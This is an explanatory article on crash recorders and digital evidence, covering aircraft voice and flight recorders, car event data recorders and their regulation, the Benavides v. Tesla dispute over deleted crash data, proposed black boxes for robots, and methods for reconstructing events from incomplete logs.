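Airliners have had to carry recorders for more than half a century, and almost every new car now has one. Regulators specify what these recorders must store, how accurately and for how long. Engineers have become very good at protecting stored data from a crash. When investigators can't get the data they need, the reason is more often a gap in the recording, or that someone else holds it, than crash damage.

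### What an airliner records

An airliner normally carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls. American rules list 88 measurements for airliners built since 2002 and set a range, an accuracy and a sampling rate for each. The recorder must store altitude once a second, for example, and vertical acceleration eight times a second. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' microphones and another microphone in the cockpit, which also picks up alarms, switches and engine noise.

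Investigators can partly check the two recorders against each other. If the data show that an engine lost power, the audio may contain the change in noise and the pilots' explanation of what they were doing about it.

Both recorders keep their memory in an armoured, insulated case. These are the main tests that the case must pass under ED-112A, a standard from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE:

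| Hazard | Test |
|---|---|
| Impact | A shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, lasting 6.5 milliseconds |
| Piercing | A 227 kg weight with a steel pin, dropped from 3 metres |
| Crushing | A force equal to the weight of about 2.3 tonnes, for 5 minutes |
| Intense fire | 1,100 °C for 1 hour |
| Smouldering fire | 260 °C for 10 hours |
| Water | 30 days in seawater, and the pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres |

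A crash recorder's case protects the data stored inside it, but it doesn't help if the recorder has already overwritten the important part or stopped before the crash. Both happened in 2024.

### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a Boeing 737-9 was climbing through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a panel called a door plug blew out of the fuselage. The cabin lost pressure rapidly. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

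The aircraft landed safely, so the landing did not test the recorders' armour. The cockpit voice recorder kept running, and because it held only the latest two hours of sound, it recorded over anything older. To save the audio, somebody had to cut the recorder's power by pulling its circuit breaker, but NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that nobody did (Los Angeles Times, 2024). A maintenance team went to fetch the recorder, but Townhall quotes Homendy as saying that "it was right at about the two-hour mark" by then.

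Investigators had no recording of the pilots' conversation during what Homendy called "a very chaotic event" (Carrier Management (2024)). They still had the flight data, which helped narrow the search for the door plug that a Portland teacher eventually found.

Early voice recorders overwrote old audio because their tape loops held only 30 minutes. Pilots have objected to longer recordings on privacy grounds. A two-hour recording is too short for a serious incident after which the aircraft lands and stays powered, and it can be too short for a long flight. Claims Journal (2024) traces the debate over recording length to Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014. The aircraft flew for about seven hours after leaving its planned route. Even if searchers found its voice recorder intact, a two-hour recording would probably not cover the turn off that route.

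The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, has called since 2016 for 25 hours of audio on aircraft built from 2021, and Europe adopted that limit. The United States stayed at two hours until Congress ordered a change in 2024. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) carries out the order. The rule from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, covers newly built aircraft:

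- Airliners, and large aircraft designed for airlines with 30 or more seats, need a 25-hour recorder if their makers built them on or after 16 May 2025, according to FAA guidance.
- Smaller aircraft have later deadlines in 2027 and 2029. AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* gives the extra cost as up to about $5,209 per aircraft.

Older airliners will fly for decades, so the rule for new ones will improve the fleet only slowly. The 2024 law also requires airlines to refit existing aircraft within six years (PolicyRisk, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*, 2026).

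In its final report on the accident, NTSB (2025) asked for both longer recordings and better airline procedures for saving them. Longer recordings seem more dependable, because a procedure works only if the crew remembers it right after an emergency. With 25 hours of memory, the Portland maintenance team could have arrived the next morning and still found the full recording of the accident. The circuit breaker is also a weakness, because a pilot with something to hide could pull it before the event instead of after it.

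### The last four minutes of Jeju Air flight 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, overran the runway and hit an embankment that held navigation equipment, killing 179 people. Investigators recovered both recorders, but the NTSB found that they had stopped recording about four minutes before the crash, as ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash* reports.

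The recorders stopped at 8:58:50 a.m., four minutes and seven seconds before the aircraft hit the structure, according to the official preliminary report (The Korea Times, 2025). The missing period therefore includes the crew's turn back towards the airport and the wheels-up landing, the decisions investigators most need to understand.

The preliminary report found the remains of Baikal teals, a kind of duck, in both engines, but did not explain why the recorders stopped or why the landing gear was up (SBS's *Duck DNA reportedly found in engine of Jeju Air plane after crash*). The leading theory in the weeks after the crash was a total loss of electrical power. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* reports that the aircraft's automatic position broadcasts ended at the same time as the recordings.

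If that theory is right, one fault stopped all three records. The two flight recorders take different inputs and sit in separate cases, and receivers on the ground store the broadcasts. But all three records depend on electricity from the aircraft, so they are not independent records of what happens during a power failure.

American rules require airliners built since April 2010 to have a backup supply that runs the voice recorder for about ten minutes after the main power fails. The Jeju aircraft dated from 2009, before that cutoff. Such a supply would have covered the whole gap in the audio, but it would not have saved the flight data, because the sensors and the computer that collects their readings would still have had no power.

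Investigators at least knew when the gap began and how long it lasted, so they could look for other evidence of what happened in those four minutes, such as video, radio calls and the wreckage.

### What triggers a car's recorder

A car's *event data recorder*, or EDR, is usually part of the computer that controls the airbags. American rules for EDRs are in a federal regulation, Part 563, which CustomsMobile reproduces in full. Carmakers do not have to fit an EDR under the regulation, but any they do fit must comply with it. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had a compliant EDR. In the European Union, EDRs have been compulsory in all new cars since July 2024.

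The recorder works in three steps:

1. While the car is running, the recorder keeps the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and continuously overwrites them.
2. A crash triggers it. The trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset.
3. The recorder copies the data to permanent memory. The crash may have cut off the battery, so capacitors supply the power for this.

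If an airbag fires, the recorder must lock the data so that no later event can overwrite them. It also stores up to two lesser events. The manufacturer can choose whether, once the memory for these is full, another such event replaces an old one or goes unrecorded.

The trigger excludes some of the most serious accidents. Suppose an 1,800 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries the person along. The car slows by about

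50 × 75 / (1,800 + 75) = 2 km/h

This is a quarter of the threshold. Unless the collision also deploys a restraint, the recorder can comply with the rule without keeping any data about the pedestrian's death.

### What the recorder must store

Part 563 requires 15 data elements. These are the most useful ones for working out what happened, with the longer recording times that NHTSA is phasing in:

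| Data element | When and how often | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Change in forward speed during the crash (*delta-V*) | For up to 250 ms from the start, 100 times a second | ±10% |
| Indicated speed | For 20 seconds before, 10 times a second | ±1 km/h |
| Accelerator position | For 20 seconds before, 10 times a second | ±5% |
| Brake pedal pressed or not | For 20 seconds before, 10 times a second | None given |
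| Driver's seat belt fastened or not | Once, 1 second before | None given |
| Time at which the driver's front airbag fired | Once | ±2 ms |

Steering, anti-lock braking and stability control are optional. If the manufacturer stores them for download, they must meet the same recording times.

The list contains no date, time of day or location. Instead, the recorder counts how many times it has powered on and stores that count at the crash and at the download. If the two counts are 2,140 and 2,141, the car has been switched on only once since the recorded crash, presumably for the download. If the second count is 2,440, somebody drove the car afterwards, or the record belongs to an older collision.

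The timing of pre-crash samples is also less exact than the sampling rate suggests. A sample labelled "1 second before" can come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the start of the crash. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in that time, so a single "brake on" entry with that label cannot establish that the driver braked 28 metres before the impact.

### From 5 seconds to 20

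The original rule, from 2006, required only 5 seconds of data before the crash, at 2 samples a second. NHTSA had proposed 8 seconds but worried that this could overload the recorder's processor and lose data.

Researchers at Virginia Tech later studied for NHTSA how much the 5 seconds left out. The recorder missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. They then used data from instrumented cars in ordinary traffic to see how long drivers' actions before a crash take:

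| Type of crash | Half of cases fit within | 90% of cases fit within |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 4.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Intersection | 12.6 to 15.1 seconds | 16.0 to 18.6 seconds |
| Leaving the road | 3.2 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Intersections take longest because the study counts the approach as well as the crossing. A driver who ran a stop sign may have passed it well over 5 seconds before the collision.

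In December 2024 NHTSA therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at 10 samples a second. At 100 km/h, a car moves almost 14 metres between samples at the old rate and under 3 metres at the new one. The old rate could miss a driver briefly pressing the wrong pedal between two samples.

Carmakers were supposed to comply from September 2027, but they objected that the new recorders needed more memory and larger capacitors. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, gives them more time. The new requirement applies to 25% of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from 1 September 2028, and that share rises by 25 percentage points a year to 100% from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

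The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay, arguing that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory. NHTSA itself estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder, which is hard to reconcile with claims that the burden was disproportionate. But NHTSA worried that a manufacturer that couldn't meet the deadline could lawfully switch its recorders off, since the regulation covers only cars with EDRs. Investigators would then have no data instead of 5 seconds' worth.

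An investigator who examines a car built in 2030 will have to find out which version of the recorder it has, because missing data from 12 seconds before the crash could be a fault in one car and normal in another of the same age.

### How accurate and how protected the data are

Delta-V is the usual measure of crash severity. The recorder calculates it by adding up accelerometer readings, so small errors can build up. Crash tests are an unusually good way to check the result, because laboratories fit the same car with much better instruments.

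Niehoff and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of Event Data Recorders in Full Systems Crash Tests*, made this comparison for 37 tests of cars from General Motors, Ford and Toyota. The recorded delta-V was wrong by about 6% on average, which is within the 10% that Part 563 later allowed. Some recorders had a more serious problem: they stopped before the crash was over and so recorded too small a change in velocity. The cars predate the regulation, which now requires a field showing whether the recorder saved the complete file. All the tests took place in laboratories, and a real crash with several impacts at odd angles is harder to record.

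The figure for speed before the crash needs more caution. Manufacturers choose which part of the car to measure it from, and they often choose the wheels, so a skid can make the figure wrong.

Car recorders also have to meet far weaker survival tests than aircraft recorders. Part 563 requires the data to remain readable for at least 10 days after a standard frontal or side crash test, but has no test for fire or water. It exempts accelerator, engine speed and brake data from the crash test, presumably because laboratories tow the cars into the barrier with the engine off.

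The regulation also does not require protection against deliberate changes. Locking the memory stops the recorder from overwriting an airbag event, but it does not stop someone with the right equipment from altering the data. A group within the engineering association IEEE warned NHTSA that outsiders might delete or copy crash data through the car's diagnostic port. It asked for encrypted digital keys that would lock the data but keep them accessible to the owner. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of a rule about deadlines.

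The rules on access are stronger. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others can retrieve them only under listed exceptions. Manufacturers must also make sure a tool for reading the EDR is on sale within 90 days of selling the first car. A crash victim's expert can therefore usually read the recorder without the manufacturer's help.

### Recording who was driving

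An EDR can show that a car braked, but if software can also operate the brakes, investigators need to know whether the driver or the software was in control. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a separate recorder, the *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD).

The two recorders store different kinds of data. An EDR stores a few seconds of continuous measurements around a crash, while a DSSAD stores short entries over a much longer period, whether or not the car crashes. Regulation 157 requires an entry when:

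- the system is switched on or off, with the reason it went off
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system begins to bring the car to a safe stop because the driver has not responded
- the car detects a collision or a severe failure

Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second or so. Suppose a DSSAD records a request to take over at 14:05:10, the driver's steering at 14:05:16 and a collision at 14:05:17. The driver was formally in control at impact, but had been for only about a second. Without the first two entries, the record would not show the software's part in the accident. Several events can occur within one second of a crash, so entries with the same timestamp must still show their order.

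The regulation also requires that the data be protected against manipulation, such as erasure, and survive crashes as severe as those in UN crash tests. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

The United States has no equivalent requirement. The IEEE group also asked NHTSA to adopt its own DSSAD standard, IEEE 1616.1, and described the device as a "Scientific Witness" that can distinguish human from machine operation. NHTSA refused for now. It noted in May 2026 that it was taking part in UN negotiations on a global regulation for automated driving, which may include a DSSAD. If the United States votes for such a regulation, NHTSA will have to consider a domestic version but need not adopt the same text.

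Neither the UN regulation nor the IEEE standard covers driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to watch the road at all times. This is a large gap because drivers do stop watching the road, and after a crash their lawyers and the manufacturers argue about what the software was doing.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using the company's Autopilot driver assistance. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked car and then struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

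The car had recorded far more than an EDR is required to. After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs its data into one file, called a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that this car's snapshot contained video, EDR data and messages from the car's internal network, and reached Tesla within about three minutes. After Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion.

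For years Tesla maintained that it did not have this file. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the dispute unfolded:

- In May 2023 the victims' side began asking for the crash data and for the video Tesla can make from a snapshot, which shows what the car's software detected.
- Tesla searched its servers under two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. It found some camera video and diagnostic data but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.
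- In August 2024 the victims' lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash.
- After a joint inspection that October, their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla. Tesla then admitted that it had been on its servers all along.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that an anonymous hacker examined a copy of the contents of the car's computer and found the data within minutes. The data had survived only because a file marked for deletion remains in storage until other data overwrites it.

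The recovery could easily have failed. Two months after the crash, a police investigator had taken the computers to a Tesla service centre. The technician testified to never switching on the computer that held the snapshot, but Tesla later acknowledged evidence that it had been running. An expert for the victims explained that switching it on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, which might have overwritten the snapshot.

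#### Accident or concealment

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had hidden the data deliberately. They said somebody at the company had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, and Tesla had talked the police investigator out of requesting it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. The lawyers asked the judge to rule against Tesla without a trial on the merits, or at least to treat the car as defective.

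Tesla called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer Joel Smith told the newspaper that the company had been "clumsy" and described events as a "perfect storm". He also argued that Tesla had no reason to hide data that supported its case.

Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent. In April 2025 she ruled that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and analysing the data. She refused the harsher penalties, partly because the victims' side by then had everything it had asked for, with three months left before the trial. Electrek's account goes further than the court did by treating deception as established.

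At trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. The video showed the car's software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, while the victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. The recording accurately showed what the software detected, but the jury still had to decide who was responsible.

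In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Judge Bloom should not have let the jury hear the evidence about the missing data. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), among others, filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also backs Tesla, listed the case as pending that summer.

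#### When the manufacturer holds the record

Tesla was the defendant, held the only easily accessible copy of the file, and had the only staff who knew how to search for it. When it reported finding nothing, the court and the victims could not tell whether the file was missing or the search had been poor. For at least a year and a half, the effect was the same whether Tesla had made an honest mistake or concealed the file.

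A confirmation of receipt stored outside both the car and Tesla would have shortened the dispute. If a third party had received a hash of the snapshot on the night of the crash, everyone would have known that the file existed and could have checked whether a version produced later was the original.

The rules for EDRs would not have helped much. They guarantee that outsiders can buy a tool to read the EDR, but Part 563's definition of an EDR excludes audio and video, and its list of data elements does not cover what driver assistance software detects. The manufacturer can therefore be the only party able to read the most informative part of the record.

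Better security could make it even harder for victims to get crash data, because controls that keep out thieves and forgers also keep out a victim's expert unless the law gives that expert access. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that extracting the data from a crash today would be impossible. Aviation avoids this problem by giving the recorders to a public investigator, who does not have to ask the manufacturer what is on them.

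For now, preserving crash data depends on victims acting quickly. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard can hold data going back to the day of purchase, though the data is in a proprietary format and "super painful" to extract. After a serious crash, he advises making sure nobody touches the computer and documenting who has handled it.

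### A black box for robots

Robots have no equivalent of an airliner's flight recorder. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed one, which they called an *ethical black box*. It would continuously store a robot's sensor readings, actions and relevant parts of its internal state, all timestamped. Where possible, it would also store the reasons for the robot's decisions.

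Winfield and Jirotka modelled their proposal for robot recorders on the whole aviation system, including its independent investigators as well as its flight recorders. If only the robot's maker could read the recorder, a householder would have to rely on the maker for the evidence, as the Benavides family did in 2023.

Standards have only partly adopted the idea. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, includes recording for accident investigators. It lets designers and buyers choose among several levels of transparency, so it does not make a recorder compulsory. In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a more detailed draft open standard for social robots, such as those that assist people in care homes.

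## Reconstructing events from an imperfect record

Even with a good recorder, investigators have to work out what happened from a list of entries. Some entries may be false or missing, and different events can leave identical entries. Investigators therefore combine the log with other knowledge and try to rule out explanations that don't fit.

### From artifacts to an account

For computer evidence, Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) describe this process in *SoK: Timeline based event reconstruction for digital forensics*, a survey of the field. Examiners work from *artifacts*, which are single pieces of data that they can extract and interpret, such as a log entry or a file's timestamp. The process runs roughly as follows:

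1. An event changes the system. Opening a document, for example, may add a log entry and update a timestamp.
2. Later activity alters or overwrites some of these changes, until somebody preserves the data.
3. Examiners extract the surviving artifacts, convert their timestamps to one format and sort them into a timeline. Each timeline entry has a time, a source (the exact place the data came from) and a context (what the time refers to, such as "last modified").
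4. They filter and group the entries, and propose events that could have produced them.
5. They test each proposal, sometimes by repeating the suspected actions on a similar machine, and discard those that don't fit.

A timeline entry such as "Last modified 14:02" is a value in a field, not an event. Somebody may have edited the file at 14:02, but an automatic backup or a wrong clock could also explain the value. Breitinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the event that took place from the *inferred event*, the examiners' reconstruction of it. The same entries may support several inferred events, at most one of which is right.

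Inferred events also tend to be broader than the entries behind them. "Okafor emailed a patient's file to a newspaper" combines opening an email program, attaching a file, connecting to a mail server and sending the message. Software can search a timeline for such patterns, but people have to write them and revise them when programs change. Some tools also present inferences as data. They may list "Google search" as an event when they have found only the kind of data that a search leaves.

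In 2012, Hargreaves and Patterson built a system that listed the artifacts each inferred event should have left. It recorded which of these it found and which it did not, so an examiner could see how well the entries supported the conclusion.

### The robot's early bump

The cleaning robot's log is short enough to work through in full. Kacianka and colleagues assume the robot takes 30 seconds to cross the room in a straight lane and 5 seconds to turn around.

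| Second | Entry | What the robot should have been doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | START | Setting off on the first lane |
| 35 | BUMP | Reaching the wall after 30 seconds |
| 70 | BUMP | Reaching the opposite wall, after turning until second 40 |
| 90 | BUMP | Driving along the third lane, after turning until second 75 |

The robot should have reached the next wall at second 105, but it hit something 15 seconds early, about halfway along the lane. The room was empty apart from the vase, which is therefore the obvious candidate. If the windows were also closed, so that no cat could get in, Kacianka and colleagues consider it highly likely that the robot broke the vase.

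Only the four times and the words "START" and "BUMP" come from the log. The lane and turning times, the empty room and the closed windows all come from elsewhere, and the conclusion is only as good as they are. A low battery is a poor explanation for the early bump, since a slow robot would reach the wall late. But several other explanations survive:

- A light earthquake tipped the vase over, and the robot ran into the pieces. Earthquake records for the area could rule this out.
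- The robot veered off course and hit a side wall, and something else broke the vase.
- The vase fell after second 90. The owner was away for an hour, and the log covers only the first minute and a half.

An investigator should also ask where the vase stood, which the paper doesn't discuss. A position in a corner far from the middle of the third lane would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The lack of recorded events after second 90 also needs explaining. A working robot would have kept bumping into walls, so either the robot or its recorder stopped.

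### Pilot or machine

Kacianka and colleagues draw such reasoning as a diagram in which each fact in the log is a point. Solid arrows show causal links that the log records, and dashed arrows show links that should exist according to the system's design or the laws of nature. The model also includes "background", meaning everything that nobody knew or thought of.

They apply the method to two invented logs of a drone that flew into restricted airspace. Both begin with take-off, a period of hovering and a command from the remote control to go left. The drone then keeps going left in both logs, but the remote control's subsequent entries read "go left" in one and "no command" in the other.

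The paper uses a *counterfactual* test to decide what caused the flight into restricted airspace. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The drone is designed to hover when it receives no commands. Without the repeated commands in the first log, it would have stopped short of the restricted area, so those commands were a cause. The second log shows only one command, after which the drone should have hovered, so investigators need to find out whether a fault or an attacker kept it moving.

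Someone still has to decide which of the causes this test identifies were wrongful. In both logs, for example, the take-off also counts as a cause, because the drone would have stayed out of restricted airspace if the pilot had never taken off.

Logs also don't record what would have happened otherwise. The claim that the drone would have hovered without commands is based on its design, and it may not have behaved as designed. Investigators could test the claim by flying the same model with the same software and sending it no commands.

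The simple test also fails when two causes are each sufficient. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, two riflemen shoot a prisoner at the same moment. The prisoner would have died if only one of them had fired, so by this test neither shot caused the death. A definition that Pearl developed with Joseph Halpern avoids this by also considering altered circumstances. Roughly, one rifleman's shot counts as a cause if it would have made the difference had the other not fired. The same problem would arise if the pilot had steered left while a fault was also pushing the drone left.

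The second drone log clears the pilot only if "no command" means that the pilot sent none. An explicit "no command" entry is fairly good evidence of that. If the log just has no entries from the remote control at that point, the recorder might have lost them.

### The value of an entry, and of its absence

How much a missing entry proves depends on how reliably the recorder would have captured the event. The calculation is easiest with *odds*, the chance that something happened divided by the chance that it didn't. Even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a probability of 50%. A new finding changes the odds as follows:

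new odds = old odds × P(finding if the event happened) / P(finding if it did not)

Suppose a recorder logs 95% of file reads and never records one that didn't happen. An investigator thinks it equally likely that Dr Okafor did or did not read a certain file, and finds no entry. The chance of finding no entry was 5% if the read happened and 100% if it didn't. The missing entry therefore multiplies the odds of a read by 0.05 / 1 = 0.05, so even odds become 1 to 20, a probability of about 4.8%.

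Now suppose Okafor could have deleted the entry without leaving a sign. If *r* is the chance that an entry, once written, would have been deleted, the factor becomes

0.05 + 0.95*r*

For *r* = 90%, the factor is 0.905, and the probability of a read falls only from 50% to 47.5%. If Okafor would certainly have deleted the entry (*r* = 100%), the factor is 1 and the entry's absence is not evidence either way. Protection against tampering therefore makes gaps as well as entries more informative, because it lowers *r*.

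For an entry that is present, the false entry rate matters most. Suppose the recorder writes an entry in 95% of cases when a read happens, and in 0.1% of cases when it doesn't. The factor is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, so even odds become 950 to 1. If the chance of a false or forged entry is instead 10%, the factor is only 9.5. The probability of the read then depends on the finding and on how likely the read seemed beforehand:

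| Finding | Factor | From 1% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry, and nobody could have deleted one | 0.05 | 0.05% | 4.8% | 31% |
| No entry, with a 90% chance of deletion | 0.905 | 0.9% | 47.5% | 89% |
| Entry, with a 0.1% chance of a false one | 950 | 91% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Entry, with a 10% chance of a false one | 9.5 | 9% | 90% | 99% |

Strong evidence from elsewhere can keep an event plausible despite a missing entry. If a colleague's testimony had already made the read 90% likely, it would still be 31% likely without an entry, even if nobody could have deleted one. A rare event can remain unlikely even when there is an entry for it. If only one in 10,000 such accusations were true to begin with, an entry from the recorder with the 0.1% error rate would raise the probability to only about 9%.

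The error rate in the formula is the share of law-abiding drivers for whom a camera would produce an entry. It is easy to confuse this with the share of entries that are false, which was about one in 2,300 for the English speed cameras.

The capture rate must also fit the circumstances. A recorder that catches 95% of reads over a year may catch only 20% during an overload. A missing entry from that period multiplies the odds that the read happened by 0.8, so it is very weak evidence that the read didn't happen. Several missing entries are little stronger evidence than one if a single outage would have removed them all.

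Investigators rarely know these rates. Breitinger and colleagues found little research on how long artifacts survive, or on how to tell whether data are absent because of settings, tampering or the passage of time. They also doubt whether precise numbers are appropriate in event reconstruction. The calculation still shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on. An expert who concludes from an empty log that something did not happen is assuming a high capture rate and a low chance of deletion, and should be able to defend both.

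### Checking a rule against an incomplete log

Auditors often need to check whether an organisation followed a rule, and this may require examining many events and using some human judgment. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks as much of the rule as an incomplete log allows and returns the parts that remain to be checked.

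The algorithm treats each basic statement in a rule as true, false or unknown. Garg and colleagues describe four reasons why a statement may be unknown:

- It calls for human judgment, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.
- It concerns the future.
- Another system holds the information.
- The log may lack some moments in the past.

For a log *L* and a rule φ (phi), the algorithm computes

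reduce(*L*, φ) = ψ

where ψ (psi) is what remains of the rule. Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that ψ and φ give the same verdict on any later log that adds information to *L*, and that ψ contains no basic statement that *L* could already settle. The proof that it finishes took some care, because a rule about "every message" covers infinitely many possible messages. They restrict how people can write rules, so that the algorithm can list the relevant cases from the log.

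In the paper's example, a patient named Alice asks a hospital for her medical record on day 3. The rule requires someone in the records department to send it as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. An audit of the log up to day 7 finds the request but no reply. The algorithm returns the obligation to answer Alice by day 33, along with the general rule for any other requests.

On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The next audit starts from the reduced rule and settles who sent the message, to whom and when. For this reply, it leaves three questions to a human auditor:

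1. Did the message contain Alice's medical record?
2. Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
3. Was it infeasible to reply on day 7?

If the message turns out to be a parking notice, the hospital could still comply by sending a separate reply by day 33, as long as an earlier one was infeasible. The reduced rule also allows for this.

If the log contains no reply by day 34, the auditors can conclude that there was a violation only if they know the log includes every relevant action up to that day. Otherwise, Bob may have sent a reply that wasn't logged, and the auditors can't tell whether there was a violation.

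The American health privacy law HIPAA has 84 clauses on disclosing patient information. Garg and colleagues estimate that the algorithm could settle every basic statement in 17 of them, and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. People would have to do a larger share of the work for the other 43. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the conference paper on the algorithm, reports that it ran fast enough for practical use in tests on simulated hospital logs.

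The algorithm handles missing information much better than false information. Its guarantees depend on the assumption that a fuller log can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false" but never reverse an answer. If Bob's entry was false, the algorithm has already removed the questions that the entry seemed to settle, so the auditors need to start again from the original rule.

### Too many possible causes

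After a break-in, investigators often follow a provenance graph backwards from an alert to the entry point, then forwards to see what else the intruder affected. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A text editor changes a settings file, a command shell reads the file, and the shell starts another program. Tracing back from the start of that program leads to the editor. The editor also changes a second file that the shell had read, but the trace correctly leaves out this change because it happened after the program started.

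The order of events rules out some causes but often leaves too many possible ones. Suppose a browser visits ten websites and then saves a malicious file. The log shows ten incoming connections followed by one written file, but not which connection supplied the data, so the graph has to link the file to all ten websites. If each website had ten possible sources, and each of those had ten more, the investigator would face 1,000 possible origins after three steps.

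When a program runs for a long time, each output may depend on every earlier input, a problem researchers call *dependence explosion*. Lee, Zhang and Xu's *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* addresses this by dividing a program's run into smaller units, such as one for each request it handles, and linking an output only to inputs that could have reached its unit.

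Less detailed logs make the problem worse. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026), in *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, studied logs from commercial security software that companies install to detect attacks. The software they used records when a program opens a file, but not when it reads, writes or closes it. Suppose this happens:

1. Program P opens file A and writes to it.
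2. P opens file B and reads it.
3. Program Q opens file A and reads it.

With a full log, an investigator can tell that nothing from B reached Q, because P read B only after writing to A. The commercial log records only the three openings. P might have written to A again after reading B, so the graph must include B as a possible source of what Q read.

Windows adds more links, because it runs many operating system services as ordinary programs whose interactions appear in the log. Liu and colleagues simulated an attack that spread across six machines. The attack graph had 33 items and 53 links for the Linux file server, and 3,173 items and 6,360 links for a Windows server. One instance of a standard service on the Windows machines was connected to over 1,900 other processes.

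They shrank the Windows graphs by 91% to 98% with four rules of thumb:

- Ignore 80 Windows services whose conversations with different programs don't affect one another.
- For certain other services, link only inputs and outputs that occur within two seconds of each other.
- Merge files and settings with similar names and locations.
- Remove files and settings that only one process used.

Every step of the simulated attack was still present and connected afterwards. But the researchers chose the two-second limit because it worked on their data, and an attack that used one of those services more slowly could lose a link. Removing files that only one process used is also risky when the question is what an intruder took, because a patient's file that only the intruder's program opened would disappear from the graph.

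### When a missing link breaks the chain

An investigator who has simplified a graph can go back to the full log, unless somebody has deleted the original entries to save storage. Michael and colleagues examined how much evidence such deletion destroys. They tested several published reduction methods on logs from six attacks, using three measures:

- the share of all entries that survive
- the share that survive among entries showing a new flow of information
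- the share that survive among those that also belong only to the attack

Some methods removed as much as 93.7% of the log, and in the worst case only 7.3% of the evidence of the attack survived. Earlier researchers had mostly shown that they could use their reduced logs to answer a few chosen questions about a chosen attack, but not how many other questions they could no longer answer. For instance, one method deletes entries about things that no longer exist. Network connections are short-lived, so this could erase the record of an intruder sending out stolen data.

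LogApprox, the researchers' own method, merges similarly named files that a program uses in its routine work. It kept all the entries that identified the attacks, and removed 65% and 42% of the logs in two larger datasets. An attacker whose files resembled a program's usual ones might still go unnoticed in a merged group.

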